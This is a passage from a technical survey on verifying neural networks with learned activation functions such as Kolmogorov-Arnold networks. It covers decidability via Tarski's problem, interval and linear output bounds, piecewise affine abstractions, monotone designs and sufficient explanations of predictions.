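Agostinelli's adaptive piecewise linear units belong to the same class, since a unit with S hinges is a sum of S + 1 ReLUs. All six ReLUs in a five-hinge unit depend on the same input sum, so the unit has only seven straight pieces. Ten such units have at most 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations of pieces, far fewer than the 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, obtained by treating their 60 ReLUs as independent. Counting pieces rather than hinges therefore gives a better estimate of the work needed to verify learned piecewise linear functions.

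NP-completeness does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially. That was a separate assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models independently refuted the hypothesis in October, and that both companies published the refutations in the language of the proof checker Lean. A builder can therefore no longer rely on lower bounds on verification time that assume the hypothesis. In practice, however, nothing changes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes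 every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

The sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces, so a verifier cannot list linear cases and must reason about curves instead. For polynomials, the logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is" (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*). The algorithm removes variables one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² ≥ 4c, which no longer contains x.

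Tarski then asked whether such an algorithm still exists if statements may also contain the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that the answer is yes if and only if verification is decidable for neural networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid σ, tanh and the less common NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One half of the proof turns a network into a statement about exponentials. Wherever the network computes y = σ(x), the statement contains

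(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ,

and similar equations replace tanh and NLReLU. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could then decide the query.

The other half starts from a verifier for such networks and uses it to solve Tarski's problem. The difficulty is that a network only adds, multiplies by fixed weights and applies its activation functions, while Tarski's statements also multiply variables by each other and use exponentials. Isac and colleagues get round this by running the activation functions backwards. A query can include an unknown a and require σ(a) = x, which makes a the inverse sigmoid of x. For x between 0 and 1,

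σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because all the other logarithms cancel. At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, and their sum is −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.

Logarithms can express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers, with signs and zero handled as separate cases. They can also express the restricted exponential exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that an algorithm for deciding statements with this restricted exponential would yield one for the full exponential. They also showed how to convert any statement with the restricted exponential into the form "there are numbers such that …", which is the form of a verification query. An algorithm that could answer every verification query with logarithms would therefore yield one for deciding statements with the full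 exponential.

The second half of the theorem requires NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, their theorem therefore shows that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would be sufficient for verification to be decidable, but not that it is necessary. They also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

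Tarski's problem was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described a positive answer as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that a positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, and Berarducci and Gallinaro have now given a new proof of this. Schanuel's conjecture concerns n real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals. It predicts that, among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n satisfy no polynomial equation together. Roughly, this means that exponentials obey no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from their basic rules. Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that a positive answer to Tarski's problem is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so a proof that no algorithm exists would refute Schanuel's conjecture. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*,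 by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, surveys algorithms that depend on the conjecture to terminate or to be correct.

### What a tolerance changes

The difficulty comes from exact equality. Suppose a sigmoid network has inputs in a bounded box, and the query is whether its output ever exceeds 1. A program can calculate the largest output to any accuracy. If that output is 0.9 or 1.1, an accuracy of 0.05 settles the query. But if it is exactly 1, no approximation settles the query, however accurate. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) outputs 1 for every x. A person can prove this with a line of algebra, and Tarski's problem is in effect whether a program can always determine if such an equality holds.

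This case disappears if a small tolerance ε is allowed. Isac and colleagues describe the tolerant version as a reachability problem, in which the verifier calculates the largest or smallest output over a bounded box of inputs with an error of at most ε. They cite a proof that this problem is NP-complete for Lipschitz activation functions, whose steepness never exceeds some fixed number. The sigmoid, tanh and ReLU are all Lipschitz.

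Testing a fine enough grid of inputs estimates a network's output range to within a tolerance ε, so an algorithm exists. Suppose a network has five inputs between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input. For ε = 0.01, every point in the box must lie within 0.001 of a tested point, which takes 500 values per input and 500⁵, or about 3 × 10¹³, evaluations. The problem is in NP because a single grid point with a high output is a short certificate that the output can get that high. It is no easier than other NP-complete problems because the network that encodes a logical formula has a smallest output of either 0 or at least 1, and an estimate accurate to within 0.1 is enough to distinguish the two cases.

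The tolerance has to make the check stricter than the property being verified. To prove that the output stays below 1, a program can check whether the output can reach 1 − ε. If it can't, the property holds with a margin. If it can, the output may exceed 1 or only come close. A builder should therefore state properties with a margin that the trained network can meet.

Reachability covers more than a single threshold. Isac and colleagues prove that any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs can be built into the network itself, with a number of extra neurons proportional to the length of the property. For instance, y₁ and y₂ are both at least 0 exactly when

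−ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) ≥ 0.

If y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −0.5, the left side is −0.5 and the condition fails. In the converted network, the tolerance applies only to the final output, though Isac and colleagues note that people would more naturally expect it to apply to every neuron.

### Where the readable functions belong

Isac and colleagues do not discuss splines or Gaussian processes, but their method of replacing each function with an equation works for both. The derivation below uses that method and Tarski's theorem, and is not a published result about these networks.

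A cubic B-spline curve consists of polynomial pieces. With five grid intervals between −1 and 1, the equation y = φ(x) becomes "x lies between −1 and −0.6 and y equals the first cubic, or x lies between −0.6 and −0.2 and y equals the second", and so on. Computers store the coefficients as fractions, so the whole formula can be written in Tarski's language. Exact verification is therefore decidable for a KAN of any depth made only of splines. If the pieces are linear instead of cubic, the network is in the same class as ReLU networks.

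However, the SiLU base function that a standard KAN adds to every spline contains the exponential function, so decidability again depends on Tarski's problem. To stay within Tarski's theorem, a builder can drop the base function or replace it with ReLU, though ReLU puts a corner in every curve.

The curves of Sun and colleagues use the rational quadratic kernel. If its constant α is 1, each bump is a fraction with polynomials above and below the line. The smoothed curve with two control points from the second section simplifies to

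φ(x) = (1.2x² + 4x + 3.6) / (x⁴ + 2x² + 9).

Suppose the query is whether φ(x) < 0.75 for every real x. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it gives the equivalent condition

0.75x⁴ + 0.3x² − 4x + 3.15 > 0.

The left side equals

0.75(x² − 1)² + 1.8(x − 10/9)² + 8/45.

Squares are never negative, so the property holds on the entire number line, including all the inputs that a plot would leave out.

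If α is another fraction p/q, a bump y = u^(−p/q) satisfies the polynomial equation y^q · u^p = 1 with y > 0, so Tarski's theorem still applies. An α adjusted freely in training is technically a fraction too, but its denominator can be very large. In the common 32-bit format, a number between 1 and 2 can have a denominator of 2²³, and the equation then contains powers of more than eight million. Fixing α at 1 before training avoids such powers, so it is the better choice for a network that will be verified exactly.

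FastKAN's Gaussian functions also contain the exponential, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make the verification of FastKAN networks decidable. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying networks with Gaussian activation functions is at least as hard as deciding statements about polynomials.

The exp-centred units in neural additive models do not belong here, because their exponential acts on a trained weight and not on the input. After training, the result is a fixed number, and with a capped ReLU the unit is piecewise linear.

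### Sine on bounded and unbounded inputs

Replacing a learned curve with a formula can move a network into another class, because the usual lists of candidate functions include the sine. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that statements about real numbers are undecidable if they may contain the exponential, the sine, and the constants π and ln 2.

The sine is a problem for verification because it has infinitely many zeros. Since sin(πn) = 0 exactly when n is a whole number, statements with the sine can require their unknowns to be whole numbers. An algorithm that decided all such statements could therefore decide whether every polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do this. The exponential cannot restrict unknowns to whole numbers in this way because, as Berarducci and Gallinaro explain, any set of real numbers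 that a statement with exponentials describes is a finite union of intervals and points. For a sigmoid network with one input, the inputs that violate a property therefore never form an endless repeating pattern.

Verification queries usually restrict the inputs to a box, and the undecidability proof then fails, provided the sine's argument is also bounded. If x lies between −1 and 1, sin(100x) has 63 zeros, so it can pick out only 63 values, and a program could try them all. But sin(1/x) has infinitely many zeros between 0 and 1, because 1/x is unbounded there. Even when the argument is bounded, this doesn't give an algorithm for exact queries, which would still have to recognise exact equality. Queries that allow a tolerance are manageable in principle, because the sine is never steeper than 1.

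### Decidable does not mean feasible

A correct decision procedure can still be too slow to use. WordDisk's *Decidability of first order theories of the real numbers* notes that programmers implemented Tarski's algorithm in the 1950s and found it too slow to reach any interesting results. Current programs often use a later method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into regions where no polynomial changes sign. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so each additional variable can roughly square that time.

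The query about the noise input of the banknote classifier compares two inputs that differ only in the noise, so it has six input variables (four shared measurements and two noise values). Giving each curve's output its own variable adds 16, for a total of 22. With α fixed at 1, Tarski's theorem guarantees that the query can be decided, but 22 variables are far too many for a general decision method to handle in practice.

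A computer stores each input with finitely many digits, so every such query can be decided by trying all inputs. But five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, which is too many to try. Finite precision can even make verification harder in theory. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with low-precision whole-number arithmetic, verifying properties of individual bits is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains NP.

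Practical verifiers therefore compute guaranteed bounds instead of deciding the exact question, as the next section explains. The table shows what is theoretically possible in the worst case, and its entries for splines, kernels and bounded sines follow from the derivation above.

| Functions in the network | Exact verification | With a tolerance, on a bounded box |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, adaptive piecewise linear units, straight-piece splines, capped exp-centred units | NP-complete | NP-complete |
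| Cubic B-splines without SiLU; rational quadratic curves with fractional α | Decidable, often infeasible | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh, SiLU, Gaussian bumps | Decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU together | Decidable exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | NP-complete |
| Sine with a bounded argument | The undecidability proof does not apply, but gives no algorithm either | NP-complete |
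| Sine with an unbounded argument, combined with polynomials | Undecidable | Does not apply, because the box must be bounded |

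## Computing guaranteed output bounds for learned activation functions

Practical verifiers compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for a region of inputs. A range from 0.2 to 0.9 proves that the output stays below 1, but a range from 0.2 to 1.1 would not show whether it does. Learned activation functions make tight ranges harder to compute because every activation curve in the network is different.

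### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. For a sum, it adds the lowest values of the terms to get the lower bound and the highest values to get the upper bound. For an activation function, it takes the lowest and highest values the function reaches on its input interval.

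An increasing function such as the sigmoid reaches its minimum and maximum at the two ends of the interval, but a learned curve may peak in between. The smoothed curve with two control points from the second section equals 0.4 at x = 0 and 0.497 at x = 2, but rises to about 0.735 near x = 1. A program that checked only the ends would return an unsound range. For cubic splines, *Sprecher Networks* (2025) lists every place to check: the ends of the interval, the grid points inside it, and the points where a cubic piece levels off. Each piece levels off at two points at most, so computing the exact range of a single curve takes little computation.

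The range becomes loose when IBP combines curves. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) outputs 1 for every x. If x lies between −1 and 1, each sigmoid lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so IBP returns a range from 0.538 to 1.462. This range is too wide because IBP bounds each sigmoid separately, even though one falls whenever the other rises.

IBP's bounds can become much looser as layers are added. Suppose each layer turns two numbers u and v into u + v and u − v. Two layers turn them into 2u and 2v, so inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between −2 and 2, but IBP returns −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and IBP returns −1,024 to 1,024.

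Splitting the input region tightens the output bounds. For x between 0 and 0.2, IBP bounds the sum of the two sigmoids between 0.950 and 1.050. But dividing each input's range into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes for five inputs, and 10¹⁶⁸ for the 168-input weather model discussed later in this section.

### Bounding a curve between two lines

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each activation function between two straight lines. The bounds on later neurons are then linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so they can account for one curve falling as another rises. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, σ(x) is within 0.0071 of 0.5 + 0.231x, and σ(−x) is within 0.0071 of 0.5 − 0.231x. The slopes cancel when the two are added, so σ(x) + σ(−x) must lie between 0.9858 and 1.0142.

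*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes the tightest enclosure of ReLU that linear inequalities allow. If the neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output is at least 0, at least s, and at most u(s − l)/(u − l). These three lines form a triangle around the function's graph. In Bollig's maximum network with inputs between 0 and 1, the first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding the second neuron's output, x₂, gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5, whereas IBP gave a bound of 2. A branch-and-bound verifier would then split the first neuron into its on and off cases, which give the true maximum of 1.

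Verification tools can handle useful networks if the activation functions are fixed. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Developers work out the bounding lines or case splits for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh once and reuse them at every neuron.

A KAN has no such shared function. If a curve swings several times between −1 and 1, the best two lines around it are nearly flat, so the linear bound is hardly better than an interval. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that CROWN's bounds can be coarse for wide intervals and non-monotone functions. They also discuss Shi and colleagues' 2025 branch-and-bound method for general nonlinear functions, which splits a function's input interval and encloses each part separately.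 This method relies on split points optimised in advance for a fixed library of common functions, but learned curves need their own.

### Placing the segments on one curve

Schwartz and colleagues compute such points for every curve. They replace the curve with a piecewise affine abstraction, which consists of connected straight segments and a number e that bounds the difference between the segments and the curve. Each segment joins two points on the curve.

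To choose the points, they use an algorithm that Richard Bellman devised in the 1960s. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. The algorithm lays a grid over the curve's input interval. For every grid point, it finds the smallest error possible when the rest of the curve is covered by one segment, two segments and so on. To find the best arrangement of five segments, it tries every grid point as the end of the first segment, looks up the best arrangement of four for the remainder, and takes the larger of the two errors. One run gives the best error for every number of segments up to a chosen limit. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of grid points, so a grid twice as fine takes eight times as long.

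For example, two segments between −1 and 1 can cover a curve that is 0 for negative z and z² for positive z.

| Point where the segments meet | Error of the left segment | Error of the right segment | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| 0.6 | 0.238 | 0.040 | 0.238 |

A finer grid puts the meeting point at about 0.365, where both errors are about 0.10. Two segments of equal length would have an error of 0.25.

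### From the error of a curve to the error of the network

An error in an early curve changes the inputs of later ones. Suppose an inner curve is off by at most 0.01 and its output enters an outer curve with a weight of −2. The outer curve's input is then off by at most 0.02. If the outer curve's slope stays between −3 and 3, its output shifts by at most 0.06. If the outer curve's own segments add an error of at most 0.02, the total error is at most 0.08.

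Schwartz and colleagues repeat this step through all layers. This gives each curve a sensitivity S, and the network's error is at most the sum of S · e over all curves. In the example, the inner curve has a sensitivity of 6 and the outer curve has 1. The bound is pessimistic because it uses the steepest slope anywhere on each curve and leaves out the signs of the weights, so errors never cancel. Schwartz and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the next step depends mainly on the relative sizes of the sensitivities.

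The same reasoning can bound the effect of the noise input in the banknote classifier without any segments. If the noise curve in a unit varies by at most w and the unit's outer curve is never steeper than Λ, noise can move that unit's output by at most Λ · w. Unlike the height of the noise curve alone, this bound does not depend on the free scale of the unit. With invented values of w = 0.05 in both units and slopes of at most 0.8 and 0.5, noise could move the network's output by at most 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065. The real values could be computed quickly from the trained curves.

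### Sharing out the segments

More segments make the abstraction more accurate but the final calculation slower, so Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number and look for the best way to divide them among the curves. For example, suppose two curves are both z² between −1 and 1, have sensitivities of 10 and 1, and share six segments. A segment spanning an interval of length h lies above the curve by at most h²/4, so k equal segments have a maximum error of 1/k².

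| Segments for the curves with sensitivity 10 and 1 | Bound on the network's error |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 10 + 0.04 = 10.04 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.5 + 0.0625 = 2.563 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.111 + 0.111 = 1.222 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |

Dividing the segments equally between the two curves gives an error of up to 1.222. Using four segments for the sensitive curve and two for the other reduces this maximum to 0.875.

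With thousands of curves, there are too many possible splits to check each one. The task is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Here each curve must receive exactly one item, a number of segments, and an item is more valuable the more it reduces S · e. The general problem is NP-hard, but the weights here are small whole numbers, so dynamic programming can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the product of the budget, the number of curves and the number of options per curve. For the weather model's 2,784 curves, with an average of five segments and up to 16 options per curve, that is about 620 million steps. Schwartz and colleagues instead used a commercial integer-programming solver in their experiments.

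### ReLUs and the mixed-integer program

Every chain of straight segments is a weighted sum of ReLUs. The four-segment version of z² bends at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and equals

0.25 + 1.5 · ReLU(−0.5 − z) − 0.5 · ReLU(z + 0.5) + ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 0.5).

At z = 1, the terms are 0.25, 0, −0.75, 1 and 0.5, and they add up to 1. A curve with k segments needs k ReLUs, so the abstraction is a ReLU network with an unknown but bounded error at every curve. Solvers such as Reluplex can treat each error as an extra variable, while tools like CROWN need changes to their code.

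Schwartz and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let s be a ReLU's own input, such as z − 0.5, and suppose that s lies between −M and M. The output t then satisfies

t ≥ s, t ≥ 0, t ≤ s + M(1 − w) and t ≤ M · w,

where w must be 0 or 1. With w = 1 the inequalities force t to equal s, and with w = 0 they force it to be 0. The version in the paper's appendix uses z where s belongs, which is correct only if the curve bends at 0, so anyone who reimplements the method should put the shift back.

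If w can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow t to be as large as (s + M)/2, which is the upper side of the triangle that Antal and colleagues use. Solvers start with this easier problem, then fix the variables w at 0 or 1, a few at a time, until the bound is tight enough. Schwartz and colleagues complete the program by adding an error variable between −e and e to each curve's output. The program's largest and smallest outputs then enclose those of the original network, provided that each e bounds its curve's error.

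The query about the banknote classifier's noise input is too large for exact decision procedures, but this method could also answer it. With five segments for each of the query's 16 curve outputs, the program has 80 variables w, compared with about 13,900 for the weather model. Its abstraction error would have to be smaller than the tolerance δ.

### Results on trained networks

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on 13 KANs with between 20 and 22,200 trained parameters. Most approximate a known formula. The others include a model that predicts knee angles from the sensors of a prosthesis and one that forecasts the weather from a week of hourly measurements. In the table, each input could vary by up to 0.01 on either side of zero, except in the last column, where it could vary by up to 0.1. The curves had five segments on average.

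| Network | Constants | Width from IBP | Equal split | Optimised split | Optimised split, inputs up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin πx₁ + x₂²) | 30 | 2.958 | 2.958 | 2.672 | 3.030 |
| Product x₁x₂ | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 1.031 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 | 2.691 |
| Heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 | 1.814 |
| Prosthesis | 3,600 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 | 1.018 |
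| Weather | 22,200 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 | 0.691 |

The optimised split gave the narrowest range for ten of the 13 networks. Another network has only one curve, so there was no split to optimise. For the product and the prosthesis, the optimised split gave wider ranges than both the equal split and IBP, although the paper's abstract describes its bounds as "consistently of smaller width". On the weather model, the optimised split gave a range 29% narrower than the equal split, which was no better than IBP. The mixed-integer program therefore improved on IBP there only when the split was optimised.

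The two splits took roughly the same time to verify. Placing and sharing out the segments took longer than verification on the smallest networks, but only a small fraction of the verification time on the largest three. The same abstraction can also be reused for any number of queries. On an electricity grid model with 53,200 constants, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per program, the method timed out with both splits for all but the smallest segment budgets.

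The output bounds barely narrow when the input range is ten times smaller. This is a serious weakness for robustness queries, which usually concern small regions. If every input stays within 0.01 of zero, exp(sin πx₁ + x₂²) varies by only 0.063. If the trained network follows this formula closely, the best reported width, 2.672, is about 42 times too large.

The encoding is part of the reason. The error variables keep their full range however small the input region is, because the abstraction has to cover the curves' whole domain. A narrow query could use a new abstraction computed for the narrower intervals, but each region would then need its own. For z² with four segments, reducing the interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] cuts the error from 0.0625 to 0.000625.

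The published IBP widths barely shrink either, so they probably include the same fixed errors. The network for exp(sin πx₁ + x₂²) has the shape [2, 1, 1], and each of its inputs enters through a single curve. IBP gives the exact output range of such a network if it uses the exact range of every curve, so no sound method could then give a narrower one. Yet the optimised split gave a narrower range than the published IBP result. It would be worth repeating the comparison with IBP run on the curves themselves, which may give much narrower ranges than those in the table.

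### How a smaller error can give a wider range

Computing a range by hand makes the two failures less surprising. Let the output be 10a² + b², the sum of the two curves from the example above, with a and b between −1 and 1. Its true range is 0 to 11.

| Method | Error bound | Guaranteed range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments each | 1.222 | 0 to 12.222 | 12.222 |
| Four and two segments | 0.875 | −0.875 to 11.875 | 12.75 |
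| IBP on the curves | None | 0 to 11 | 11 |

The split with the smaller error has the wider range. With three segments, the middle one is flat and lies 1/9 above the lowest point of the curve, so subtracting the error of 1/9 gives the true minimum. With two or four segments, the chain touches the curve at its lowest point, so subtracting the error gives a value below the minimum.

Adding segments can widen the range for the same reason. For a single z², three segments give a range of width 1.111 and four give 1.125. Schwartz and colleagues also found in their experiments that the ranges from an equal split often failed to narrow as the number of segments grew. They do not explain why the optimised split did worse on the product, but a KAN can compute a product from squares, so this effect may be the cause.

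Two changes that take little computation would tighten the ranges. A verifier can report the overlap of the ranges from IBP and the mixed-integer program, which contains the true range because both are guaranteed. It can also store separate errors for above and below each chain. The curve z² never lies above its segments, so separate errors would lower the upper end of both segment-based ranges in the table to 11.

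### The error between grid points

The dynamic program measures the difference between curve and segments only at the grid points. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the error elsewhere can be larger by at most

(steepest slope of the segments + steepest slope of the curve) · Δ,

where Δ is the distance between grid points. Their implementation uses 1,000 points per curve and leaves the correction out, because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand. Strictly speaking, the published ranges are therefore estimates and not proofs. At the verification competition, with its heavy penalty for wrong answers, this would be a risky omission.

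The correction can be a substantial fraction of the error. For z² with four segments, the slopes are at most 1.5 and 2 and Δ is about 0.002, so the correction is about 0.007, or 11% of the 0.0625 error.

Using curvature gives a much smaller bound. Every segment begins and ends at a grid point, so the difference between curve and segment is smooth between neighbouring grid points. It can exceed the larger of its end values by at most Δ²/8 times the largest second derivative of the curve. For z² this is 0.000001. A program can easily bound the second derivatives of cubic splines and Gaussian bumps, so a builder can restore the guarantee, apart from rounding errors in the solver, with almost no extra effort.

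### Networks with monotone curves

A designer can also avoid the need for a search by choosing the curves so that the output never falls when any input rises. Over a box of inputs, the output is then smallest where every input is lowest and largest where every input is highest, so two evaluations give its exact range, however deep the network is.

*MonoKAN* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2026) builds such a network from cubic Hermite splines, which fix the curve's height and slope at every grid point. Even if the heights increase and the slopes are positive, the curve can still fall between grid points. For example, the piece from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with a slope of 4 at both ends is 6t³ − 9t² + 4t, which climbs to 0.556 at t = 1/3, drops to 0.444 at t = 2/3 and then climbs again.

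Such a drop cannot occur if α² + β² ≤ 9, where α and β are the slopes at the two ends of the piece divided by its average slope. Here the sum is 32, so MonoKAN would multiply both slopes by 3/√32, which reduces them to 2.12. It makes these corrections throughout training and also sets negative weights to zero. Beyond the grid, the curves continue as straight lines, so the guarantee covers every real input. The base function must also be increasing, which rules out SiLU, the usual choice, because it falls before it rises.

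MonoKAN guarantees monotonicity only for the inputs the designer selects. In COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, these are 4 of the 13 features. A verifier can set those four to their lowest or highest values, but it still has to search over the other nine. The two-corner shortcut that Schwartz and colleagues mention works only if the network is monotone in every input.

Even a partial guarantee settles some queries directly, such as whether a better test score can ever lower a job applicant's rating. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained four KANs on two test scores from 488 applicants. All four classified 85% of the test cases correctly, but both unconstrained networks gave some applicants a lower rating for a higher score, a fault that was not visible in their test accuracy. The monotone design rules out this fault. MonoKAN was the most accurate monotone model on four of five standard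 data sets and tied on the fifth, though some differences were small.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, remove the need for corrections. A B-spline rises if each of its coefficients is larger than the one before, so they compute each coefficient by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to the previous one. They also make all weights exponentials and replace SiLU with ReLU. The network is then monotone for every setting of the trained parameters, so fine-tuning with ordinary gradient descent cannot break the guarantee, whereas MonoKAN would need its corrections again.

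Neither design suits a task in which the output should rise and then fall. Krasnov and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth function is the sum of an increasing and a decreasing one, but applying the two-corner method to each part separately can give loose bounds. For example, between −1 and 1, z² is the sum of z² + 2z, which increases from −1 to 3, and −2z, which decreases from 2 to −2. Adding their separate bounds gives a range of −3 to 5, although z² stays between 0 and 1.

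### Training for tighter bounds

A less restrictive approach is to keep the curves from becoming too steep. If a classifier's top score leads the next one by 0.6, and the lead can change by at most 3 times the change in the input, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label. The 3 is a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is easy to bound from above for a B-spline on an even grid, because the slope never exceeds the largest difference between neighbouring coefficients divided by the grid spacing. Coefficients of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on a grid with a spacing of 0.4 allow a slope of at most 1.5.

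Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber (2025), in *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, exploit this structure in GloroKAN, which approximates local Lipschitz constants while the network computes its output. They report robustness close to that of networks trained on adversarial examples, without generating such examples. However, an approximate constant may be too low, and proving that the label cannot change requires a guaranteed upper bound. The paper also proposes verifying KANs with algebraic geometry, since their splines consist of polynomial pieces.

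Learned activation functions do not by themselves make a network robust. Heiderich and colleagues found ordinary KANs vulnerable to attack on two standard image datasets. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter et al. (2025) found that large KANs were consistently more robust than standard networks, but small and medium-sized ones were not. The number of grid points and the degree of the splines significantly affected robustness.

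Training can also target the verifier's bounds directly. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller et al. (2025) compute an enclosure of all possible outputs during training and adjust the network to shrink it. Polynomial-time methods are then enough to verify the trained network. Schwartz and colleagues did not test a KAN trained this way, so it remains unclear how much such training could tighten their ranges.

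Lipschitz constants can also help bound how far the network's answer may be from the truth, which output bounds do not measure. Ataei and colleagues bound the difference between their spline network and the unknown function behind the data, and this bound grows with the distance to the nearest training example. It holds only if the unknown function is no steeper than they assume, which no finite set of examples can confirm.

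A builder can simplify the network before verifying it. In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhang et al. (2025) train one KAN to control a machine and another as a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the machine can reach from the unsafe ones. They prune both, replace the remaining curves with formulas and check the result with a solver. The proof covers only the simplified controller, so the machine must run that version.

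## Proving that a few input features settle a prediction

Output bounds cover a whole region of inputs, but people often want to know why a model made one prediction, such as rejecting a particular loan applicant. A verifier can also help here by proving that a few of the applicant's features settle the decision, whatever values the others take.

### Sufficient explanations and greedy deletion

A set S of features is a sufficient explanation for an input x if the network gives the same class to every input that agrees with x on S and differs from x by at most ε in each other feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives the input (0, 1, 1), computes scores of 15 and 46 for two classes, and so predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay at 1 and feature 1 takes any value from 0 to 1, interval bounds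 put the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always has the higher score, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient. For larger networks, the paper speeds up such checks by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network whose output ranges contain the original network's outputs. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

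The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features.

Greedy remove-and-verify finds a subset-minimal set of features that settles the prediction. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the method with nine features. The program frees feature 1 and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the program fixes feature 1 again; otherwise the feature stays free. The program then does the same for each remaining feature in turn. At the end, features 4, 5 and 8 remain fixed. For each of these, the verifier found a counterexample, an input that the network assigns to another class, when the program tried to free the feature.

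The order in which the program tries the features can change the result. Suppose a model accepts an applicant whose score is 1.0 above the threshold, and the effects of the features add together. Within the allowed region, feature A can lower the score by at most 0.2, B by 0.3, C by 0.4 and D by 0.9. The program can free features as long as their maximum drops total no more than 1.0.

| Order of attempts | Freed features | Total drop | Explanation |
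|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C | 0.9 | D |
| D, C, B, A | D | 0.9 | A, B, C |

Both explanations are subset-minimal, because freeing one more feature would bring the total drop to at least 1.1. Only the explanation that consists of D is cardinally minimal. The longer explanation has three features instead of one and leaves out the feature with the largest effect.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

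Greedy deletion takes one query per feature, whereas checking every subset of 20 features takes about a million. Each query can itself be hard to solve.

This search belongs to a complexity class called Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma two P"), which contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some easily checked condition holds?" Looking for a chess move that wins against every reply is a similar problem. In this search, the choice is a set of at most k features, and the response is an assignment of values to the other features.

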